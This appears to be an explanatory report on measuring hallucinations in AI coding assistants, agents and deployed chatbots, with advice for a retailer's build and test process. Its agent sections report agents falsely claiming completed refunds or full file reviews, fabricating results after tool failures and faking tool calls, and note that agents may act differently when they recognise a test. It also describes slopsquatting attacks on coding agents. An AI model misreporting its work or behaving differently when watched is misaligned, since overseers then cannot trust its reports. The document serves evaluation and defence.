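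When the team took 500 prompts that had produced a hallucination and ran each one ten more times, 43% of the invented package names appeared in all ten reruns and 39% appeared in none. Different models seldom invented the same name, with 81% of the names each appearing in only one model's output. Only 13% were within two characters of a real package name, so most were not simple misspellings.

Spracklen and colleagues also reduced the rate of invented packages for one DeepSeek model from 16.1% to 2.7% by training it further on valid answers. But the model then solved only 25.3% of the problems on HumanEval, a standard programming test, down from 51.4%. A release gate that limited only invented packages would have favoured the retrained version, even though it was much worse at programming.

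### A replication and its corrections

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. The first three versions of the paper reported that 4.6% to 6.1% of package mentions were hallucinations. The fourth version, from November 2026, reports 3.6% to 5.0%. Both sets of figures describe the same run, so the difference comes almost entirely from the checking.

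One problem was that the earlier versions used package lists from 2025, so they wrongly counted a package as invented if its developer had registered it after the list was made but before the model named it. For the fourth version, Churilov queried each live registry with two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as absent only if both methods failed to find it in both rounds. Churilov also checked whether each package was created before or after the model named it, because a package registered afterwards did not exist at the time.

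Import names caused a larger error. The earlier versions treated every imported module's name as a package name, so they could count correct code as a hallucination. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the revision reduced the count from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions it removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 were packages that already existed, and 44 were names that no registry would accept, such as names with spaces. Eleven were uncertain, and one was a spelling variant.

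The last column below, calculated from Churilov's figures, leaves out refusals.

| Model | Earlier rate, share of mentions | Revised rate, share of mentions | Revised rate, share of generations | Prompts refused | Share of generations without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.62% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.41% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
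| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.80% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.89% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.10% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.5% | 3.1% |

The rates fell by about a fifth. If a company had allowed at most 5% of mentions to be invented, only Claude Haiku 4.5 would have passed before the revision, but four of the five models would have passed after it.

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per generation. It refused 31.5% of the prompts, a figure that includes empty replies and replies without usable code. Refusals count as generations but contain no package names, so they lower only the rate per generation. Without them, GPT-5.4-mini's rate per generation is in the middle of the five models. Churilov ran it with minimal reasoning to save money, so its results may differ at other settings.

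The revision also shortened the list of names that all five models had invented. Earlier versions reported 127 names, though the stored data gave 139, and the corrected number is 104. Of the names Churilov removed, 26 came only from correct import statements.

Some errors probably remain. Churilov matched modules with packages using a table of about 1,157 common import names, so rarer mismatches still count as hallucinations. This could partly explain why all five models had higher hallucination rates in Python than in JavaScript, the opposite of what Spracklen and colleagues had found. The rates could also be too low, because Churilov extracted only two kinds of install command and the models may have seen the published prompts in training.

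Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are about level with the best commercial models of 2024. The comparison is rough because Spracklen and colleagues got most package names by asking models for lists of packages, while Churilov extracted them from responses. The gap between commercial and open models has narrowed among the models tested, but only one of Churilov's five models was open, and it was large.

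### Standard-library names and two kinds of average

Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found a different measurement error. Modules such as `os` and `math` come with Python and are not on PyPI, so a simple lookup wrongly labels them as hallucinations. The team asked eight small open models to list useful packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four programming languages. With default settings, the average Python hallucination rate was 32.3% if standard modules counted as hallucinations and 24.7% if they did not. The largest overestimate was 9.4 percentage points, when the models reviewed and revised their answers.

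Churilov looked for the same error and found that none of the 3,445 names the earlier versions had treated as possible hallucinations was a standard module. Python code routinely imports standard modules, so an earlier step had presumably removed them. The size of the error therefore depends on how a study extracts and filters names.

Djire and colleagues conclude that previous work overstated Python rates by up to 9.4 percentage points, but they measured this error only in answers from the models they tested. Spracklen and colleagues also asked for lists, so their rates may include some standard modules. But an error of 9 points is hardly possible for GPT-4 Turbo, because its overall rate was 3.59%.

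Djire and colleagues report two averages. The micro average is the number of hallucinated package names divided by the number of all names generated. The macro average is the mean of the rates for each prompt. Suppose an assistant names ten packages for one prompt, and five of them are hallucinated. It then names two real packages for a second prompt and none for a third. The micro average is 5/12, or 42%. The macro average is (50% + 0% + 0%)/3, or 17%, because a prompt that produces no names counts as zero.

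For the smallest Qwen model's answers about Rust, the micro average was 63.1% and the macro average was 39.8%, because prompts that produced long lists tended to have higher rates. The micro average suits a company that wants to know how many bad names will reach its build system. The macro average describes a typical request, but answers that name no packages can lower it, so a tester should also report how many prompts produced no package names.

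The study's main purpose was to compare seven ways to reduce package hallucination without retraining the model. Adding descriptions of real packages to the prompt reduced the average rate from 29.7% to 18.1%. According to the full results, the descriptions lowered the rate in 24 of 32 combinations of model and language (the abstract gives 18), but in JavaScript they raised it for seven of the eight models. Another method substitutes a second model's words when the first model is uncertain. When one DeepSeek model used this method to write full programs, 29% of its Rust programs contained syntax errors.

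Djire and colleagues also told the models to install packages that do not exist. The rate for Mistral-7B rose from between 8% and 25%, depending on the language, to between 47% and 77%. The retailer should include some such requests in its tests, because an employee may misremember a package's name. A good assistant would reply that it can't find the package.

### Invented functions and parameters

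Code can import a real package and then call a function that the package doesn't have. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, tested models on 29 versions of the scientific Python packages PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They installed each version separately, extracted its functions and their signatures, and checked these against the official documentation. They could then look up a function that a model used to see whether it was right, invented, from another version, or real but not the intended one.

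In one task, the models filled in a missing function call in code from public projects. The prompt described the function and gave the package version. The models ran without tools and with reasoning turned off. The table covers functions that changed between versions, which are harder than stable ones. Each cell gives the percentage of answers with an invented function, followed by the percentage with a real function other than the intended one.

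| Model | PyTorch | NumPy | SciPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15.6 / 20.1 | 6.2 / 15.8 | 7.3 / 10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.3 / 10.6 | 6.0 / 11.6 | 1.6 / 8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.8 / 7.9 | 5.1 / 13.1 | 5.0 / 8.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.7 / 5.1 | 1.2 / 13.0 | 0.5 / 8.4 |

GPT-5.5 seldom invented functions, but it chose the wrong real one fairly often. On NumPy, another 1.1% of its answers used a function from a different version. Checking that each function exists in the installed version would therefore catch only about 15% of its NumPy errors. A test that counts only invented names, as HalluHard does for programming, would also miss most of them. Some of the answers counted as wrong may still work, because Cipollone and colleagues accepted only the function that the original programmer used.

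Models invented parameters more often when recalling a whole signature than when writing code. For PyTorch functions whose signatures had changed, 2.5% of the parameters that GPT-5.5 used in code were invented, and 1.5% belonged to another version. When it wrote out the full signature from memory, 6.5% were invented and 6.3% belonged to another version. Cipollone and colleagues suggest that models writing code use only the parameters they are most confident about. Some parameters that appear invented may be valid, because a function that accepts any named parameter can process them internally.

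A description of the function improved accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, while giving the version number did not measurably improve it. The retailer should therefore give its coding assistant the documentation for the installed versions. This won't prevent every error. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), a study of code that has to use recently changed functions, describes models that ignored the update they had received. In one example, GPT-4o-mini used the name of a new NumPy function as a variable name. Wrong parameters were the most common failure related to the updates, at 26.6%, and included both unsupported parameters and missing required ones.

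If an assistant can run its code, an error message will often reveal a call to an invented function. There is no error message if the code calls a real function that runs but doesn't do what was intended.

### When someone registers an invented name

Most invented packages fail to install, but the risk is greater if someone registers the name. In slopsquatting, an attacker publishes a harmful package under a name that models tend to invent and waits for people or agents to install it. Installing a package can run its code immediately, so the damage may occur before anyone tests the program. A simple registry lookup won't catch the package either, because the name now exists.

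In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes an early demonstration by the researcher Bar Lanyado. Models repeatedly gave the same wrong package name for a tool from the AI company Hugging Face. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name in early 2024, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. This figure doesn't show how many people followed a model's advice, because PyPI's download counts also include automated builds and copies made by mirror sites, as Cipollone and colleagues note.

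Churilov measured how often people register invented package names. Of 2,282 names that did not exist when the models produced them, 25 (1.1%) were in the registries about six months later. One had carried malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others, and some registrations may have come from researchers or people trying to protect users. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the experiment and the registries had since removed.

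Churilov was able to test whether publishing invented names attracts registrations because the list of names that all five models had invented was public for six months by mistake. In the main comparison, nobody registered any of 87 published names, while 2 of 101 similar unpublished names were registered. This is weak evidence that publication is harmless, because the groups were so small that the test could reliably detect only a rise in the registration rate from 1% to about 10%. The archived list was also downloaded only 20 times. PyPI's security team had reported that its rules left only 41 of the Python names on the earlier list open to registration, so attackers could not have used many of the published names.

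The 1.1% figure suggests that registration is uncommon, but it isn't the chance that an invented package is harmful. Attackers can register the names that models repeat most often, and a single harmful installation may expose passwords or customer data. A company should therefore check whether a package is trustworthy as well as whether it exists. Spracklen and colleagues consider lists of approved packages a blunt defence that needs constant updating, but a retailer whose programs use a few dozen packages should be able to keep its list current.

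### Checks for every build

A build is the automated process that assembles and checks a program after each change. Most of the checks above use few enough resources to run on every build. The build needs to check package names before it installs anything.

The retailer's build system could work as follows:

1. Parse the code and list its imports, function calls and install commands, including any packages named in project files.
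2. Separate standard modules and the retailer's own modules from external packages, and match import names to package names.
3. Compare the external packages with an approved list. For a new package, query the live registry, check when it first appeared and who publishes it, search for malware records, and ask a person to approve it.
4. Install the approved versions in an isolated environment without passwords or customer data.
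5. Compare function calls with the installed signatures, and run a type checker.
6. Run the program and its tests.

The build should stop if a package is missing from the registry or its status is unknown. A temporary registry failure will delay some good builds, but the retailer can run the lookup again. Since no working program needs a nonexistent package, a zero-tolerance rule is easier to justify here than for errors in prose. Signature and type warnings need more judgement, because some valid code triggers them.

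The tests should cover the errors that would cost the retailer most. For the returns program, they could include a parcel delivered just before the end of a month, an order from abroad and an order with no delivery date. An employee should write the expected results from the current policy, and the coding agent should not be able to change them. The build system should run the tests, since coding agents sometimes report work they did not do.

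The retailer should keep the results of failed builds as well as successful ones. If an agent invents a package, gets an error and corrects the name, the final program contains no hallucination. The retailer needs the records of failed builds to see how often the agent invents packages before letting it install anything without approval. For each model version, the retailer should record the number of requests, refusals, package mentions and invented names.

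## Testing agents: fabricated steps, tool results and reports of completed work

A build system can catch an invented package, but it can't show whether a coding agent read the files it claims to have reviewed. An agent's plans, tool calls and final report can all contain fabrications, and some of its actions take effect before anyone reads the report. If the retailer's policy assistant misstates a refund rule, an employee may still be able to correct it, but an agent with access to the payment system may already have sent the money.

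### How an early error reaches the final report

Suppose the retailer lets an agent handle refunds. A customer wants to return a coat. The agent has the numbers and dates of her two orders but must look up their contents.

| Step | What the agent does | What the tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plans to refund the latest order, 4432, because "it contains the coat" | (no tool call) |
| 2 | Looks up order 4432 | Product 88203, £95, delivered 2 March |
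| 3 | Refunds order 4432 | £95 refunded |
| 4 | Reports: "I have refunded £95 for your coat" | (no tool call) |

The coat was in order 4417 and cost £120. Order 4432 contained boots, which the customer is keeping. The agent invented only the premise in step 1, but every later step relied on it. Both tool calls succeeded, and the final report looks just like one from a correct run.

An agent can also invent a tool or an argument, such as an order number. It can misreport a tool's result, for example by giving the customer a refund number when the payment system returned an empty field. It can also claim to have issued a refund that it never attempted. An invented tool usually causes an immediate error message, but an invented premise or a false report may not.

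### Comparing the report with the final state

Testers can compare an agent's report with the final state of the environment, such as a retailer's order database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) did this for 9,876 runs in which agents served simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 616 of these, the agent's closing message claimed an action that had not happened, such as a refund. In another 753, the agent either passed the customer to a person or admitted that it had not finished. The other 361 were ambiguous.

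False success therefore made up 36% of failures but 6% of all runs. In the airline and retail tasks, it made up about 10% of all runs. Advani sorted the closing messages by matching phrases such as "successfully", and human labels matched this sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

In telecom, only 3% of failures were false successes. The simulated customer there could check the state independently, which may have kept the agents' reports accurate. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because the data include only one such setting and 15 cases.

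Advani also examined some older coding agents that record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. They recorded success in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%). These counts exclude runs that ended without a recorded status and all runs by two agent designs that recorded success whenever they finished.

A state comparison requires the tester to know what the final state should be. In the coat example, the agent would pass a test that checked only for a refund but fail one that also checked the order and the amount. The method also misses an agent that reaches the right state by breaking the rules, for example by skipping an identity check. It can't test an agent's claim to have read something, because reading a file doesn't change it.

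### Replaying the log

A tester can check such claims by matching each statement in the final report with a tool result in the log. *LEDGER* (2026) describes an interface that lets a reviewer trace a claim back to the actions and files behind it.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and used logs to check which files each agent opened. A file counted as opened if a tool result contained at least one line found only in that file. A judge model then compared the agent's report with the list of unopened files. The table shows results for five of the models and the total.

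| Share of runs (%) | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention a gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All twelve models | 32.1 | 13.3 | 18.7 | 35.9 |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, and 80.4% of those incomplete reviews were misleading, including those where the agent didn't mention the unopened files. Such an omission misleads a user who asked for a full review, though it isn't strictly a hallucination because the agent states nothing false. Grok 4.6 has the lowest rate of false claims in the table and the highest rate of unmentioned gaps, so a test that counted only false statements would make it look much more reliable than it was.

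The files contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%. Requiring agents to delegate to subagents increased the share of complete reviews, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews, depending on the model, were still misleading.

These rates don't apply to agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce false claims. Their rule for opened files was also lenient, as 17.8% of the runs that opened every file covered less than half of the lines. A log can show that text reached the model, but not that the model used it.

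Log replay can also reveal misreported tool results. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave agents tools that always returned unusable results. In the main experiment, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 14.1% of responses either asserted a value that the result didn't support or gave a false reason for withholding one. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error and 45.3% when it reported "ok" but replaced the value with a redaction marker.

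*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) suggests that agents hide failures because training favours answers that look complete, and because tool errors often appear only as brief messages with no instructions on how to respond. Sethi and colleagues' results suggest that a brief error message can be enough if it is explicit. They also required the model, before answering, to write a line stating whether retrieval had succeeded, which reduced the rate to 0.87%. But every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so this doesn't show whether the instruction also makes agents report failure when a tool has worked. They checked their judge model against human labels on only 30 responses.

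The retailer can apply this by making its payment tool return an error whenever the refund number is missing. It should also test the agent with an empty refund number and a status of "ok", in case the tool ever returns that combination.

Some agents report a result without calling any tool. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found this in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. This was largely due to the harness, the software that carries out a model's tool calls. When a model wrote a tool call and a final answer together, the harness accepted the answer and never ran the tool. One Qwen model called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with a different interface. The retailer therefore has to test its agent with the harness it will use for customers.

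Log replay has a weakness in the coat example, because the log does contain a £95 refund. Gurram's checking program avoids this by working out which tool calls the request requires and accepting only values from those calls. This method depends on a correct answer key, but in 360 of the 945 tasks the program could check, the benchmark's stored sequence of calls contradicted the request.

The log must also be genuine. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into an incident where OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The payment system should therefore keep its own record that the agent can't edit.

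### Asking a judge model for the first faulty step

A judge model can read a whole trajectory and look for the step where the agent went wrong, even if nobody has specified the correct final state. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this and defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right result. In the coat example, that is step 1.

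AgentHallu contains 693 trajectories from seven agent frameworks, averaging 7.6 steps each. Of these, 443 contain a hallucination, which AgentHallu assigns to one of five categories: planning, retrieval, reasoning, tool use, and human interaction, where the agent passes on a user's mistake. The categories are broad enough to include arithmetic errors and unnecessary tool calls, which many researchers would not call hallucinations.

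Ten annotators compared each result with the known answer and marked the step responsible for any hallucination. Language models drafted solutions and suggested steps for the annotators to check. Before discussion, the annotators agreed on whether a run contained a hallucination in 98.9% of cases, but on the responsible step in only 77.9%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the solutions and were also among the models tested, so the labels may favour them slightly.

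| Responsible step found (%) | All hallucinations | Reasoning | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1 | 64.4 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 35.0 | 53.4 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.4 | 44.9 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5 | 32.7 | 57.6 | 4.9 |
| Random choice | 8.7 | 10.3 | 7.2 |

Errors in tool use were the hardest to locate, perhaps because the judge has to keep track of how each call changed the environment. Errors were also harder to locate in longer runs. GPT-5 found the responsible step in 40.3% of runs with at most five steps and in 23.9% of those with eleven or more. When it received each run one step at a time, its overall score rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, but it had to process more than three times as much text.

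Even deciding whether a run contained a hallucination was difficult. GPT-5 was right 70.6% of the time, while flagging every run would have been right 63.9% of the time. The runs were hard cases, because the team had removed those on which four judge models fully agreed. Newer models may do better, though most of those tested on HaluCheck's agent runs also had low accuracy.

Judge models also tend to rate a run as successful when the agent sounds confident. Advani tested five of them on telling false successes from real ones, and the best had an AUROC of 0.64. Giving that judge the full task specification did not improve its result. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it was not trained on. If reviewers read the 10% of runs the classifier ranked as most suspicious, half would be false alarms, but they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13%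 using the best judge.

The classifier learns how false reports tend to be worded and doesn't check whether a report is true. Its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. The retailer could train a classifier on labelled runs of its own agent and use it to choose which runs people should review.

### Freezing a run at a risky moment

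Agents rarely repeat a run exactly, which makes fabrications hard to reproduce. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by saving everything an agent has received up to a risky moment and asking different models for the next action. In one case, an agent has to send passwords to two colleagues, Mike and Mark. It tries to open its chat with Mark, but the screen still shows the chat with Mike. An agent that assumes the switch worked will send Mark's password to Mike.

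MIRAGE-Bench counts an action as hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the run or what the agent can currently observe. It doesn't count wrong actions that result from poor planning or missing knowledge. Among the models with complete results, hallucination rates ranged from 29.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. Those models are now old, but the variation between situations is still useful. The same models hallucinated in 41% to 65% of cases when the user's goal was impossible to achieve, but in only 0% to 15% when a pop-up appeared on the screen.

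The rates are approximate, because the judge model agreed with human labels on only 75.6% of a sample of 160. They also apply only to moments chosen for their risk, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean an agent fabricates at 30% of its steps. Since the test stops after one action, it can't show whether the agent would have noticed the mistake.

The method suits the retailer. If the refund agent confuses two orders in a trial, the retailer can save the run up to the point just before the error and test every new version of the agent from there.

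### How errors accumulate over a run

Fabrications add up over the steps of a run, just as false claims do over a long answer. If an agent has a 1% chance of fabricating something at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one fabrication in 20 steps is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Over 100 steps, it is about 63%.

Real steps are not independent, because some tasks are harder than others and an early mistake affects what follows. Suppose nine tasks in ten never cause a fabrication, while the tenth has a 10% chance of one at every step. The average is still 1% per step, but only about 9% of 20-step runs contain a fabrication, and those runs usually contain more than one. A retailer that knows only the average rate per step can't calculate the rate per run, so it has to measure whole runs.

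Recovery also lowers the number of fabrications that reach the final report. If the steps are independent, the 18% falls to about 10% when the agent corrects half of its fabrications, and to 2% when it corrects nine in ten.

Gurram measured how often a single wrong argument makes an agent's final result wrong. After a model wrote its first tool call, the program replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent then continued with the result for Manchester. Over 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Of the 516 tasks that the agents completed correctly without the change, 286 went wrong with it. In more than half of those 286, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument.

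These were mostly older models in one harness, so newer agents may recover more often. However, the tested models' requests named the right city, so the models could have detected that the result was for a different one. In the coat example, the agent is already treating order 4432 as the right one, so the tool's result gives it less reason to check again.

The experiment also shows that a weak checker can greatly underestimate an increase in errors. A panel of three judge models, given only task descriptions as reference answers, measured an increase of 2.5 percentage points instead of 22.

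### Repeated attempts and pass^k

An average success rate can hide tasks on which an agent succeeds only some of the time. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced a consistency measure called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. Its retail tasks include returns and exchanges, and agents have to follow rules such as refund policies, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes.

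If a tester runs a task n times and c runs succeed, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successful ones. The tester then averages over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, there are ways to choose three successful runs in 4 of the 10 possible sets of three, so pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the success rate of 80% would give 51%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average.

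*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites τ-bench's result for GPT-4o, which completed 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have completed about 2% on all eight. GPT-4o must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others, a difference that can't be seen from the single-attempt rate alone.

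Newer agents are inconsistent too. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents passed 19.3% of single runs but passed all five runs in only 13.8% of series of five. Of the 24 tasks passed at least once, only 12 were passed every time. When a benchmark's earlier runs were repeated, scores tended to fall for runs that had passed and rise for runs that had failed. These changes largely cancelled out, so the averages hardly moved.

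A low pass^k can also mean that an agent fails a task every time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of decisions in analytical work, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on one group of tasks, where the same failures recurred across attempts. On another group, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, so it solved each task either every time or never. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates these cases by dividing tasks into those an agent solves consistently, inconsistently or never.

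The retailer should use the same three groups for its refund agent, and count a run as successful only if both the refund and the report are correct.

### Simulated conditions and agents that recognise a test

Most of these tests use simulated customers and tools, which can raise or lower the measured rate. Gurram ran four OpenAI models on the same 80 tasks with simulated and real tools. The models gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of simulated runs and 11.6% of real ones, a difference that could be due to chance. For GPT-4.1 alone, the rate was 8.8 percentage points lower with real tools, so the two conditions may not be equivalent for the retailer's own agent.

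The details of a simulation can also affect the results. In Sethi and colleagues' test, a tool returned the same unusable result however often the agent retried, whereas a real payment system may work on the second attempt. A simulated customer who accepts every answer may give the agent less reason to check its work than one who asks for a refund number. The retailer should include both kinds of customer in its tests.

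An agent that recognises a test may report its work more carefully than it would in normal use. Smyth and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by using neutral prompts and the models' usual software. They note that their measured rates are too low if models make more false claims when they believe nobody is watching. The retailer can check for this by replaying the logs of live refunds in the same way as the test logs and comparing the rates of false claims for similar requests.

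## Observation of deployed systems: audits, court records and incidents

Most outsiders cannot read a company's live logs, so some audit deployed systems by putting questions to products that the public already uses. Others collect errors that came to light after someone relied on them, for instance in court. Auditors know how many answers they tested, but they choose the questions themselves. Collections of errors record real consequences, usually without a count of all the answers the systems gave.

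### Asking the same questions every day

From mid-July 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions included whether voters need identification and how much money asylum seekers receive. Staff scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October, reports that the chatbots answered many of the questions reliably. None of them repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics, but several gave one answer for the whole UK on rules that differ between its four nations.

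Some of the errors were outdated facts. The weekly allowance for asylum seekers in accommodation with meals rose from £8.86 to £9.95 in June 2025. More than a year later, several chatbots still gave the old figure, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

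Outdated web pages may explain some of these errors. Full Fact's *Scottish council corrects outdated asylum seeker support figure* (2026) reports that Stirling Council's website wrongly gave the allowance as £8.86. It is unclear whether any chatbot used that page, but an answer based on it would have been faithful to an official source and still wrong, as when the retailer's assistant quotes the old return period.

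Gemini made a different mistake about the number of migrants who arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. Full Fact found that it had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, to get 12,210. The subtraction was correct, but the result included arrivals on 1 August. A checker that confirmed both source figures could still have missed the error if it didn't compare the dates they covered.

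Several chatbots changed their answers from day to day. When Full Fact asked them when England last won a major football trophy, they answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won its latest European title.

A chatbot can answer the same question differently by chance, so a changed answer doesn't necessarily mean that the system changed. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave ChatGPT identical prompts ten times. For several claims, it answered "true" five times and "false" five times. A chatbot with a constant 80% chance of answering correctly has a 32% chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) of being right on one of two consecutive days and wrong on the other.

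Drift is a lasting change in behaviour, which may come from a new model, a new prompt or different search results. To detect it, a tester needs several answers to each question every day. A rise from two wrong answers in ten to nine in ten would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

Asking five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks produced about 7,700 answers. These can show how stable the answers to those questions are, but not how often the chatbots err on other questions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting over 14 days. Because the questions were new, the results show how the chatbots handle fresh facts but can't show whether the answer to an old question has changed.

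Publishing corrections can also affect later results. In the first five months of an earlier Full Fact trial, chatbots made 39 major errors about false claims circulating online. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept giving incorrect information. Such improvements help users, but they may not extend to questions without a published fact check.

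### What news audits count as errors

The BBC led an audit of AI assistants' answers to news questions, coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In mid-2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from four assistants. The headline result in EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) is that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem of any kind. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details and outdated facts, affected 20%. The 20% figure is the closest to a hallucination rate, though some of the sourcing problems would also count as hallucinations. In their full report, the EBU and BBC describe improvements since an earlier BBC study but caution that the two sets of results are not directly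 comparable.

*Introducing NewsBench*, by the American startup Forum AI, reports a 90% chance that a chatbot's answer about the US midterm elections has a material flaw. Forum AI counts factual errors, partisan lean and citations to foreign state-controlled media as flaws. Nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI calls its 12,542 responses "expert-judged", but the newspaper reports that the company's own AI model, which experts helped build, graded them. Without knowing that model's sensitivity and specificity, readers can't correct the 36% figure for the model's grading errors.

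NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, audits chatbots every quarter. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. The audit used ten claims then in the news, so rates from different quarters may not be comparable.

Audits of money questions show more clearly what users could lose. The British consumer organisation Which? gave chatbots accuracy scores from 58% to 67%. ChatGPT invented a savings product, while Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. People may well act on such answers. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* cites Open Data Institute research which found that users tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems because they overlook signs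 of error or trust the system more than themselves.

### Legal research tools and clinical notes

Legal publishers sell research tools that retrieve cases and statutes before writing an answer. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, tracked how vendors advertised these tools. He found that most vendors made exaggerated claims about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's summary, *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

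Magesh and colleagues (2025) ran the first preregistered test of AI legal research tools, reported in *Hallucination-Free?*. They put more than 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 17% to 33%.

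Those products have changed since the test, but errors still reach the courts. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, describes *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026. A lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers. The case shows that output from specialised tools still needs checking, but one case is not enough to tell whether the rate is still near 17%.

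Some doctors use software that drafts a clinical note from the transcript of a consultation. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (2025), Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from generated notes. The clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of these hallucinations to be major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. That is about one major hallucination in every 155 sentences. The notes also left out relevant information, with an omission rate of 3.45%. Because the notes came from experiments, the study can't show how many errors doctors would correct before signing.

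General chatbots did much worse on medical questions. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) reports that half of the answers from five chatbots were "somewhat" or "highly" problematic. Much of the gap is probably due to differences in the task and the unit graded. A generated note can follow the transcript, and most of its many sentences are sound, whereas the chatbot study graded whole answers.

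### Invented cases in court filings

Charlotin maintains a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material, usually citations of cases that do not exist. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, and a few in which someone only alleged that a party had used AI. It doesn't cover every false citation or every use of AI in court.

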